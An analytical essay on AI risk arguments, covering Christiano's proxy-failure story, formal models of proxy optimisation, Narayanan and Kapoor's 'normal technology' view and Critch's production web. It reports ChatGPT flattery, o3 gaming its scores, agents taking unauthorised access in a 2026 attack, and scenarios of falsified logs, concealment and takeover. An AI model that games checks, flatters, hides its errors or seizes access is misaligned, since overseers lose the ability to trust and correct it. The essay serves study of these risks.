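People will want to use this power for things they care about, so they will choose proxies. Christiano expects these to work at first and then come apart from their purpose:

- Companies serve customers, and profit measures how well they do it. Eventually the best ways to raise profit are mostly manipulating customers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft.
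- Police forces bring down complaints and make people feel safer. Eventually they do this by hiding their failures, suppressing complaints and manipulating citizens.
- Legislators pass laws that seem to address real problems. Eventually the most effective way to seem helpful is to weaken people's ability to see what the problems are.

For a while people notice the problems, improve the proxies and ban the worst abuses. But as the systems become more complex, this work gets too hard for unaided humans, so they hand it to AI, which also learns by trial and error and needs a measurable target. For example, a city might buy an AI auditor to check its AI police force. If the city judged the auditor by how many disputes it closed, the auditor would have the same fault as the police force.

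In the last step, human reasoning no longer determines what happens. Christiano doesn't expect a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People really get richer for a while, and educated observers disagree about whether the new arrangements are worse than corporate lobbying or corrupt officials. Some states try to slow down but fall behind their rivals.

Something like the second example happened on a small scale in New York's police department, without any AI. CompStat, a system that tracked crime figures, affected officers' pay and promotion. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, reports that in one year recorded crime was down 80%, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40%. The manipulation of the figures came to light because people inside the institution could see it and talk about it. Clarke worries that AI systems would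 be harder to inspect. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that an AI system is easier to inspect than the person it replaces, though perhaps not than a whole institution.

### A model of proxy failure

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned the first half of this story into mathematics. Their model has a human who wants a better world and a robot that can change it. It makes these assumptions:

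- The world has L attributes that the human cares about, and more of each is better.
- Resources are limited, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
- The human gives the robot a proxy that depends on only J of the attributes, where J is less than L.
- The robot keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as it can go.

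The model does not specify how the robot works. Their first theorem is that if the process settles down, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. The proof is that if a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a measured attribute, which would raise the proxy further.

For example, suppose a school has 100 hours and spends *a* of them on skills that a test measures and the other *b* on everything else. The true value of the education is √*a* + √*b*, so an extra hour on something adds less the more hours it already gets. The authorities see only *a*, and the school starts with 20 hours on tested skills.

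| Tested skills (a) | Everything else (b) | True value (√a + √b) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

At first the target helps, because the school had been neglecting the tested skills. After 50 hours the measure keeps rising while the education gets worse. By 80 hours the measure has quadrupled, but the pupils have lost everything they gained. An inspector who looked only at the first 50 hours would correctly conclude that the target was working.

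The second theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell shows that, under certain conditions, optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually makes the outcome arbitrarily bad. Loosely, the first condition is that changing the world too far in any direction leads to something either impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one attribute the proxy omits can fall low enough. The school doesn't meet the second condition, because nobody can spend fewer than zero hours on a subject, so the loss stops at 10.

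Nothing in the model seeks power, and the robot needn't know that people exist. But one of the missing attributes might be people's ability to intervene. If keeping that ability uses resources that could raise the proxy, the first theorem implies that the ability will also end at its minimum. A believer in instrumental convergence could say this restates her own argument, since she also predicts that a system will take resources from everything outside its goal. The difference is that the model simply assumes a system that optimises without limit. Much of what Thorstad and Gallow dispute is whether real systems will do so.

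### When chasing a proxy does no harm

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that the second theorem is a poor explanation of why proxies fail. Neth points out that the theorem only covers what would happen if some attribute could fall far enough, and it may not be able to. The theorem's first condition also rules out any measure of value with a lower limit, yet proxies can fail even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

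His own conditions are easier to check. The weaker one, Minimal Balance, holds when at least one unmeasured attribute is above its minimum in the best possible state. In that case, maximising the proxy never leads to the best state. The stronger one, Actual Balance, holds when some unmeasured attribute is above its minimum today and any state with that attribute at its minimum would be worse than today's. In that case, maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing.

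The school example meets both conditions. Its value is highest when 50 hours go to everything else. When no hours do, the value can't exceed 10, which is below the starting value of 13.4. But small changes to the example make the harm disappear.

Suppose the school is badly run and uses only 20 hours on each kind of teaching, wasting the other 60, so the value is 8.9. A relentless focus on the test would put the wasted hours to use and raise the value to 10. That is well short of 14.1, but the pupils are better off than before. Actual Balance fails here, although Minimal Balance still holds.

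Or suppose the tested skills matter most, with a true value of 2a + b. Both conditions then fail. Moving from 20 tested hours to 100 raises the value from 120 to 200, so maximising the test score gives the best result available, even though the test still ignores something people care about.

Neth also proposes measuring how much value is lost by maximising a proxy. In the original example, maximising the test yields 4.1 less than maximising the true value (10 instead of 14.1) and 3.4 less than leaving the school alone. If finding out and pursuing the true value would use up more than 4.1 in value, the school should stick with the test, though doing nothing would be better still.

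Actual Balance seems plausible for a whole society, which already devotes a lot of resources to friendship, privacy and much else that no statistic measures, but less plausible for a single failing institution with a lot of waste to remove. All these results concern the long run. They don't establish whether a proxy will become harmful in a month or a century, so they can't show that Christiano's scenario would happen before people had time to react.

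### Changing the proxy in time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend changing proxies regularly rather than giving up on them. The human should give the robot whichever goal would currently add the most value for the resources it uses, then choose again before that stops being true. At the start of the school example, an extra hour on tested skills adds about twice as much value as an extra hour on anything else. At 50 hours both add the same amount, and a head teacher who knew this would stop there.

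This guarantees an improvement only if the robot doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react, and lets people adjust its target. People also need to know how much each attribute matters at each point. Neth objects that people who could measure all that would hardly need a proxy.

Neth prefers a more modest rule, "chill optimization", which means pursuing the best proxy available and stopping when things start getting worse. This requires only a rough sense of whether life is improving. He finds the rule plausible for public policy. For AI, the rule also requires a system that lets people switch it off.

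In the model, a bad proxy does lasting damage only if nobody changes it, and Christiano describes how people could become unable to change it. In his story, they can't tell whether life is getting worse, because AI systems are also optimising the statistics and news they would consult. Events move too fast for them, and reform meets resistance. His argument depends mostly on these claims about society, none of which the theorems support.

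### Flattery in ChatGPT

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon found that it praised almost anything they told it, a result of optimising a measurable proxy, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was an extra training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Approval is a natural proxy for helpfulness, but it is easy to game because people tend to approve of answers that agree with them.

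The checks before release had a similar weakness. OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery and relied on the test and trial results.

The case closely fits the early steps of Christiano's account. Developers used a measurable signal, the signal diverged from what they wanted, and the checks meant to catch the problem missed it. But people didn't lose control. They noticed within days and complained in public, and the company reversed the change. Extreme flattery is easy to notice, though, and a model that slanted its advice slightly towards what each user wanted to hear might have kept its good ratings for much longer.

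### What engagement ranking does to users

Engagement on social media is the best-studied proxy of this kind. Platforms want to show posts that users value, and they measure this by engagement, such as clicks, replies and likes. Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited Twitter's ranking algorithm in February 2023 for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). They collected posts that the algorithm had chosen for several hundred users, along with the posts those users would have seen in chronological order, and asked the users about both.

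Among political posts, 62% of those the algorithm chose expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed. Hostility to the other political side appeared in 46% of the algorithm's political posts and 38% of the chronological ones. Users said the algorithm's political posts made them feel worse about their opponents, and they didn't prefer these posts to the chronological ones. Across all posts, however, they slightly preferred the algorithm's selection. The proxy therefore no longer matched what users wanted from political posts but still worked modestly well overall, much as in the school example somewhere past 50 hours.

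In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) tested whether the feed changes people, which an audit of this kind can't show. For ten days during the 2024 American election campaign, they used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers, moving posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes up or down. Seeing fewer or more of these posts shifted people's feelings towards the other party by just over two points on a 100-point scale.

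In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed engaged more with the platform, and their views on several political questions became more conservative. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect in the other direction, partly because users kept following the conservative activists it had led them to follow. Neither switch significantly changed how people felt about the opposing party, so the experiment doesn't confirm that the ordinary algorithm makes users more hostile.

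The lasting effect was small and seen on one platform, but it is the most relevant finding for Christiano's argument because it shows that removing a proxy doesn't always undo its effects. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has gone much further, claiming that recommendation algorithms push users towards extreme views because people with extreme views are easier to predict. Clarke repeats this claim, but none of these experiments tested that mechanism. X's users could also still choose the chronological feed, so the experiments showed that people were influenced but not that they had lost the power to stop it.

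### Cheating on tests in frontier models

When a model cheats, its developers' measurements become unreliable. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 tried to manipulate its score in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks, about 30%. On a larger set of mostly simpler tasks, the rate was 0.7%. One likely reason for the gap is that the models could see how the research tasks would be scored.

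That result is old for this field, but METR's trouble in assessing GPT-5.6 Sol showed that the problem persists. The METR case is a more direct example of Christiano's third step than the flattery case, because the cheating undermined the measurements that people use to check a system. But unlike the people relying on the measurement in Christiano's scenario, METR knew that its measurement had failed, and said so.

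### Christiano does not deny the drive

Christiano makes the argument from power-seeking himself in Part II, although Part I is sometimes read as an alternative to it. He says training will plausibly produce systems that seek influence, and that developers might get such systems almost every time even if they tried hard to avoid them. Such a system would score well in training, because scoring well is a good way to be given influence. It would behave helpfully until a crisis, such as a war or a cyberattack, allowed many systems to fail together in a way that people could not reverse.

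Christiano also links the two parts in a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, which arranges reward hacking on a scale. At one end, a system flatters the people who judge it. Further along, it writes code to cheat their tests, falsifies its logs, or takes over a server to hide its errors. At the far end, AI systems collectively disempower humanity so that nobody can later lower their scores.

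He doesn't expect steady progress along this scale, because people would catch and penalise the cruder attempts. But a penalty can teach a system either not to tamper or to tamper only when nobody will find out, and he doesn't know which it would learn. He considers the outcomes in the talk speculative, puts their chance in the tens of per cent, and expects clear experimental evidence beforehand if the danger is real.

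Part I also includes power-seeking. A company's AI that captures regulators to raise profits is gaining more control over people than its task calls for. But Part I doesn't describe a general drive for power. Each system seeks the influence that its own measure rewards, so the police system doesn't try to influence markets.

### Shulman on where the story ends

The researcher Carl Shulman objected in the comments on *What failure looks like* that its wording misleads readers. A Vox article had presented Part I as a future in which people become irrelevant but nobody attacks them. Shulman thinks that if AI systems really took control, they would end up controlling armies too, and people could not regain their position even if they united. He wanted it made clear that the scenario ends with AI in control of military force.

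Christiano agreed that robot armies matter in Part II and that an AI takeover would follow Part I fairly soon, perhaps within about a year, mainly because technology would be advancing so fast by then. But he did not think that badly chosen goals alone would lead AI to kill people in the short term. He thought developers could train systems to choose actions that people would rate as acceptable after watching a video of the results. Even after things had gone badly wrong, the videos would still look fine, and the real problem would be too complicated for people to see.

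Shulman replied that Christiano himself had described how such a system might tamper with the camera. Christiano answered that most ways of tampering involve steps that a weaker AI could spot and penalise, so this defence would fail only late. Shulman also doubted that people would stay only half in control for long. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo the damage, while people who had lost the power to do that would soon lose everything else.

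The two disagree less than it first seems. Christiano says he focused on the earlier period because people could still do something then, and that his median expectation is that they will solve enough of the problem to avoid catastrophe. But his concession matters for anyone who wants an account of catastrophe that doesn't involve AI seeking power, because in his view Part I describes how people lose control, and what follows involves AI systems that take it.

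### Why people might not recover control

Christiano says that people "ultimately lose any real ability to influence our society's trajectory", but he says little about why they could not regain it. Clarke noticed this gap and suggested five reasons. Organisations that give up AI lose out to those that keep it. Powerful people who profit from the systems block regulation. The measures all look good, so it is unclear whether anything is wrong. Society comes to depend on the systems. The systems may also resist change.

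The first three mostly explain delay. All three have slowed action on climate change, for example, but people still have the power to cut emissions. Clarke and Shah both put more weight on dependency and resistance.

People could come to depend on AI even if it had no drives of any kind. Clarke compares this to electricity, which hardly anyone would give up if researchers discovered tomorrow that using it would make the distant future worse. If AI replaced most doctors and lawyers, medical and law schools would close, and after a generation nobody could take over the work. He also points to early farmers, who may have been less healthy than the hunter-gatherers before them. They could not go back, because foraging would no longer feed their larger populations and they had probably lost some of the skills.

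This makes recovery difficult but not impossible. A society that knew what was wrong could reopen its medical schools and replace the systems one at a time. It could also keep the AI and change what the AI aims at, an option with no equivalent for the early farmers. Dependency would be permanent only if people also remained unable to see the problem, or to agree that it existed, for as long as civilisation lasted.

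Resistance to reform would explain much better why the loss of control is permanent, but it brings back the disputed claim that AI will seek power. A system that opposes reform because reform would lower its score is protecting its goal, which is what instrumental convergence predicts. How far it would go depends on its design. Clarke thinks that a police system judged on complaints at the end of each day might offer people better protection if they didn't complain, but would have no reason to spend years changing public opinion. A more general system with long-term goals might divide its opponents or cut funding for research into better alternatives. Someone who doubts that most capable AI will seek power should also doubt that it would resist in this second way.

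Clarke's closest historical parallel has the same limitation. Māori tribes in New Zealand traded land to the British for guns and tools. Each tribe had good reason to do so, because tribes without guns were devastated in wars between tribes. By 1872 the British had substantial control over the country's future. Much of this happened through bargains that seemed sensible at the time, as in Part I. But the British also wanted the land and had an army, and they broke agreements, confiscated land and fought wars to keep what they had gained.

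Part I alone therefore gives good reasons to expect that people would recover slowly and after great harm, but weaker reasons to think they could never recover. Those who reject a convergent drive to seek power can strengthen the case for permanent loss of control only by explaining why nobody would manage to correct the systems even if the systems didn't resist. One possible explanation is that people would lose the economic leverage that makes institutions respond to them.

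## The view that AI is a normal technology

In Christiano's story, people hand decisions to AI faster than they can check the results. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor think institutions will move too slowly for that to happen. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, and they think people can stay in control without drastic new policies or technical breakthroughs.

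Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will have a convergent drive to seek power, but they don't claim to have ruled it out. Their main argument is that organisations won't give an AI system power over anything important until it has worked reliably in less important uses.

### Why adoption takes decades

Narayanan and Kapoor separate three things that people often lump together as AI progress. Researchers invent methods, such as large language models. Companies turn the methods into applications, such as a tool for drafting legal documents. People and organisations then adopt the applications, which usually means changing how they work. A method can improve suddenly, but most of the benefits and risks come with adoption, which is much slower.

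Electricity is their main precedent. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric power had little visible effect on productivity figures. The gains came when factory owners redesigned whole buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers. Generative AI looked similar in August 2024, when 40% of American adults used it but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

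Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier helped compile a list of about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their future, such as whether they will commit a crime. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. More complex models can fail in ways that tests miss. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which comes too late to warn the doctor.

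Developing applications can be slow for the same reason. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades. Each round of improvement needed more driving on real roads, and safety limited how quickly companies could expand that driving.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is the ability to change one's surroundings. People who fear superintelligence often instead picture intelligence as a single scale on which AI will overtake humans. Modern humans have nearly the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. In Narayanan and Kapoor's view, AI is another tool, so the relevant comparison is between AI and people who use AI.

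Narayanan and Kapoor divide loss of control into two steps. Growing capability would give AI systems more power, and powerful systems would then act against people's interests. They accept that capability will probably keep growing indefinitely. People who fear superintelligence tend to think that nobody can stop highly capable systems from gaining power, so they concentrate on aligning them. Narayanan and Kapoor want to stop the systems from gaining that power.

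Narayanan and Kapoor borrow methods for controlling AI from engineering and computer security. Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access it needs for its task. Circuit breakers stop it when it crosses a preset limit. Designers can make its actions reversible, and monitoring can alert a person when something looks wrong. They don't want a person to approve every action, because the person would end up approving actions without checking them or the company would lose out to less careful rivals. They expect a growing share of human jobs to consist of controlling AI.

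"AI as Normal Technology" bases its optimism partly on a prediction that AI won't be much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. A system that could talk its supervisors into anything would be much harder to control.

### Bad objectives, accidents and social harm

Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of the case that alignment is hard. They agree that people struggle to state objectives completely and correctly. They also think that training models to refuse harmful requests will never be reliable, because harm depends on context that a model lacks. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer's request from a fraudster's.

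Narayanan and Kapoor expect accidents too, but think companies often have good reasons to prevent them. Among self-driving car developers, Waymo had a reputation for caution and came out ahead. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025. Uber had a notoriously lax safety culture and had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think differences in safety helped cause these outcomes, though a few companies are weak evidence.

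They also say that this pressure failed in the social media industry. Anyone can see a car crash, but it is very hard to prove that a social media algorithm caused a particular harm, so companies had little reason to make their algorithms safer. The harms in Christiano's scenario are also hard to trace, so although slow adoption would give people time to react, they might not realise that they needed to.

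Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is a normal technology, its social harms matter more than catastrophic ones. These harms include job losses in particular occupations, entrenched discrimination, mass surveillance, the decline of the free press and the concentration of power. People and organisations cause them by using AI for their own ends, so the harms can occur without any AI system seeking power. Narayanan and Kapoor see a partial resemblance to Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating harms, but think such harms are unlikely to be existential.

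### A robot that fetches paperclips

Narayanan and Kapoor answer the paperclip example with the case of a robot told to get paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips, and its owners would immediately shut it down and redesign it. A system with this flaw would fail too early for anyone to trust it with a factory, let alone the world's resources. They attribute this to the way organisations normally adopt technology, not to luck.

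They admit that some designs are especially prone to bad objectives. One example is an agent trained to maximise a single score over a long period, like the one in the boat race. But they expect such agents to be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world.

The argument works well for a system that misunderstands what people want, but less well for one that understands and doesn't care. Such a robot would know that stealing would get it switched off, so it could pay for its paperclips until nobody could stop it from stealing them.

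*Do humans know when to stop?* (Nageswaran, 2026) reports an argument by the journalist John Burn-Murdoch that points to another weakness. AI has to be reliable nearly all the time to replace a worker, but it might need to succeed only half the time to do large-scale damage by hacking. An AI system could therefore be dangerous long before it was reliable enough for a cautious organisation to adopt.

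### Deception and speculative risk

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a system might behave well only until it has enough power, and that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour. They call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. Developers have an advantage because they can examine a model's internals, and they can use other AI systems to look for deception. If a deceptive system escaped detection, it would still face obstacles such as financial controls, safety rules and well-defended computer networks.

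How long these advantages last depends on how capable the deceptive system is compared with its inspectors. Christiano's worry that penalties may only teach a system to hide better also applies here.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help settle the question. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but only because their measurements were imprecise, and better measurements settled whether it would. They say nuclear war is different, because further observations are unlikely to tell us whether it will happen. They also reject numerical estimates of AI risk as a basis for policy, since forecasters have neither similar past events nor a precise model to work from, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

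### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means acting now to limit the damage from shocks that nobody can predict. Governments could hire more technical experts, fund research into how criminals use AI, and require companies to report harmful incidents. They could also protect whistleblowers, the free press, and workers' position in the labour market.

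Other measures defend likely targets. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training protect people from fraudulent messages, whether a person or an AI system wrote them. Controls on dangerous materials and equipment make it harder to build a biological weapon, wherever the builder got the instructions.

Most of these steps would be useful no matter what AI turns out to be. The two sides disagree about how many people should have powerful AI. Those who fear superintelligence often favour nonproliferation, which means limiting powerful AI to a few organisations that governments can watch. Narayanan and Kapoor want to spread it more widely.

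| Policy | If AI is a normal technology | If superintelligence is coming |
|---|---|---|
| **Incident reports, early warning systems, whistleblower protection** | Helps | Helps |
| **Licences for building powerful AI, bans on open models** | Concentrates the market and creates single points of failure | May help to contain it |
| **Open models, more competition, several regulators** | Spreads power and gives defenders better tools | May make it harder to control |

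Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that governments could enforce nonproliferation. Many organisations already know how to build capable models, and the cost keeps falling, so enforcement would require increasingly draconian restrictions. If the restrictions did work, many applications would depend on the same few models, and one flaw could affect them all, as when worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only researchers at a few companies would have the access needed for the deepest safety work.

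Narayanan and Kapoor also think putting models in charge of safety could backfire. A developer might let a chatbot read users' search histories so it can judge whether a request is malicious. But this would give the chatbot more private data and more discretion, making it more dangerous if it were misaligned.

They recommend that governments cautiously pursue the policies in the last row and prepare to change course if AI develops differently. Changing course would be difficult with open models, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

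### Objections from the authors of AI 2027

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and soon reach superintelligence. Its 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, argues that they look only at the most cautious adopters. Hospitals may hesitate to adopt sepsis tools, but one study found that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. This shows that AI can spread without the slow official process that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, though this kind of adoption would not put AI in charge, because a doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion still makes the decision.

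The AI Futures Project also argues that only a few adopters matter much: governments, armed forces and, above all, the AI companies themselves. These companies face little regulation and already use their latest models. If they automated their own research, AI capabilities might rise so quickly that slow adoption elsewhere would make little difference. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their essay, but Shulman thinks control of armies would decide whether people could ever regain power.

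In its reply, the AI Futures Project sees no reason why AI should stop at about the human level in forecasting or persuasion, since exceptional people and better methods have repeatedly surpassed what came before. It compares Narayanan and Kapoor's safeguards to ordinary computer security, which works well against ordinary criminals but not against a determined foreign intelligence service. An agency such as the CIA also has to make sure its own employees aren't spies. The AI Futures Project therefore thinks that control can provide extra time while AI is roughly as capable as people, but that safety will later depend on alignment.

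The reply also rejects the category of speculative risk. Forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates of the chance of nuclear war by 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. In March 2020 some people dismissed warnings of a pandemic for relying on unproven assumptions. The AI Futures Project says that being very unsure about a danger is no reason to act as if it didn't exist. This is right, but only partly an objection to Narayanan and Kapoor, who want more research on such risks and favour many measures that would help if the risks were real.

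### What both sides agreed

In November 2025 the two sides published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that alignment is unsolved and that AI systems will continue to be misaligned, often in ways that tests miss. They therefore argued that people should treat every system as possibly misaligned and never give one enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is. They also agreed that current AI should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons, and that rapid progress in secret would be dangerous.

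Narayanan and Kapoor thus clearly accept that alignment is hard, and their doubts about catastrophe don't depend on training going well. They still disagree with the other side about much more capable systems. *AI 2027* predicts that every other form of control will fail as AI becomes superhuman, which would make alignment essential.

The statement defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best humans. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view of AI as a normal technology would have failed or stopped being useful if someone built and deployed such a system within ten years. They don't expect this, because they think developers could build it only through long experience in the real world. In a passage that the statement quotes, they add that they are more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself repeatedly. Three people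 who wrote *AI 2027* also signed the statement, and they gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035.

### What they changed after the incidents of 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor still claim that adoption will be slow. In 2026 Narayanan told Yascha Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, that the transformation will still take decades because there are so many bottlenecks between capability and its effects. The essays they list in *At a glance* include *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, from June, and *AI agents can’t yet do open-ended AI research*, from August.

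They did change their minds about AI companies. In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, they wrote in their newsletter article *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* that they had paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and test models, and had trusted companies too much to take basic precautions. They also said they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields, such as hacking, while remaining weak in others.

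The first admission affects their answer to the paperclip example, because that answer assumed a flawed system would fail somewhere harmless. OpenAI's agents did fail before anyone gave them important work, but the failure damaged another company. The agents also took access that nobody had given them, so withholding it did not stop them.

Narayanan and Kapoor still regard the attack as mainly a security failure, and say that known methods of control would have prevented it. But they disagree with security experts who consider control a solved problem. They think control will keep up with more capable agents only if companies invest in research, turn existing methods into usable tools and reorganise themselves so that staff use them. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and think companies would achieve more by spending extra money on control than on alignment. They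 judge a rogue agent by the specific harm it could do, and reject the idea that it is catastrophic in itself. They consider hacking urgent because agents can do it without human help.

They have also changed their view of hacking. In 2025 they wrote that automated searches for software flaws tended to favour defenders, and that restricting such tools would be counterproductive unless this changed. They now think better agents could plausibly give attackers the advantage, and they call for urgent action even though they aren't certain.

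Narayanan and Kapoor also say the incidents give their view some support. The agents' behaviour became public while they were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done, which fits the prediction that dangers will appear gradually and visibly. But Wijk and colleagues found that the agents rarely thought about hiding from people, so the attack is little evidence that agents would be caught if they tried to hide. The public reacted fiercely, and Kapoor and Narayanan say that whether this changes how companies behave will be a test of their framework.

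## Automated companies that stop serving people

Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to hold back from giving AI important work until it has proved reliable. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks competition could make it too hard for them to hold back. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) describes how automated companies could use up what people need to live, even though no person or AI system planned it.

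### The production web

The story begins with software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do almost all of their work, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies negotiate faster than the rest, so they trade more and more with one another. Some supply materials, land, buildings and power, and others have robots that can build nearly anything from these. Together they can keep operating without buying anything from outside the group. Critch calls this network a production web. Within a few years most of its companies have replaced all their workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

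People benefit at first, because goods are cheap and plentiful. But the companies switch to digital currencies, since banks run by humans are too slow, and this leaves auditors without a paper trail. Competition law offers little help, because its test is whether consumers are better off, and they seem to be. Even board members can't tell whether their own companies are serving people or just keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies and can't shut them down. The companies no longer need to please anyone, and they gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines don't need.

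### Why replacing one company changes little

Critch calls the competition behind this story a robust agent-agnostic process. It is robust because it continues after a disturbance, and agent-agnostic because the outcome hardly depends on who does which part. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still gets there.

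Critch retells the production web story with different details to make the same point. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and prosper until stricter countries give in. Every version ends the same way. Because Critch wrote the endings, the retellings explain his claim but are not evidence for it.

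Suppose a building firm requires a person to approve every contract, which takes two days. Its automated rivals reply within a minute and charge less. The firm can keep its rule and lose its customers to them, or drop the rule and become like them, so an automated company ends up doing the work either way. Persuading or closing one company therefore achieves little, but a rule that made every building firm wait for human approval would remove the advantage of skipping it. Critch notes that it can be easier to talk a whole group out of going to a restaurant than to talk one member out of it.

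All this assumes that slow companies lose. One reader objected that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and that customers may turn against automation. The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe supports this objection, but even a modest advantage from automation adds up if it lasts.

### Selection without a drive to expand

Suppose cautious companies produce 90% of an economy's output and grow by 5% a year, while fully automated companies produce the other 10% and grow by 20% a year.

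| Years later | Automated companies' share of output |
|---|---|
| **0** | 10% |
| **10** | 30% |
| **20** | 62% |
| **30** | 86% |
| **40** | 96% |

This is selection, the spread of systems or organisms that gain influence, whether or not they aim to. No company in the example changes its goals, and none has to value growth for its own sake. The automated companies may grow faster simply because their costs are lower.

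A convergent drive belongs to an individual agent, which would try to gain resources even without competitors. Selection instead depends on differences between companies, so if a law held every company to 5% growth, the automated companies' share would stay at 10%.

If some companies' AI systems came to value expansion for its own sake, and this made those companies grow faster, selection would make such systems more common. Christiano makes a similar point in Part II of *What failure looks like*, where he lists organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth as things that tend to gain influence once they appear. Someone who doubts that most capable AI systems will start out seeking power still has to consider whether competition would favour the few that do.

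### Which large-scale harms need no harmful intent

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, sort the ways AI could harm a whole society by who is responsible and what they intended.

| Type | How the harm happens | Does anyone intend harm? |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Diffusion of responsibility** | Many groups build the technology, and none is mainly responsible for it | No |
| **2. Bigger than expected** | Hate speech that a company generated to test a filter leaks onto the internet | No |
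| **3. Worse than expected** | An email assistant learns that users approve of its advice more when it makes them anxious | No |
| **4. Wilful indifference** | A company keeps a profitable system despite warnings that it harms users | No, but the company accepts the harm |
| **5. Criminal weaponisation** | Criminals build AI to hurt people | Yes |
| **6. State weaponisation** | States use AI in war or to control their citizens | Yes |

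The production web is their main example of the first type. A real example is the 2010 flash crash, when trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off American shares within minutes. The crash is evidence that automated systems can cause harm nobody intended, but it isn't evidence that such harm would last, because people stepped in and reversed the damage.

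Critch and Russell explain why people might not be able to step in next time by pointing to the fossil fuel industry, which people built and now struggle to regulate. They also mention ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else, and then have to protect the trees. These comparisons make lasting dependence easier to imagine but don't show how likely it is. The 2023 version of the story also has a less bleak possible ending, in which people shut the companies down and then face decades of hardship and perhaps famine. That would be a disaster, but not an existential catastrophe if society eventually recovered.

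### Would aligned companies warn their owners?

In the comments on Critch's 2021 post, Christiano objected that the story works only if alignment has already failed. A company aligned with its shareholders would automate and trade as fast as any other, but for their benefit. Competition rewards companies for producing a lot, whether or not they value production above everything else, so competition doesn't explain why the shareholders would stop benefiting. An aligned AI chief executive would tell the board where events were heading. If food or oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure them for the shareholders as it had to build factories.

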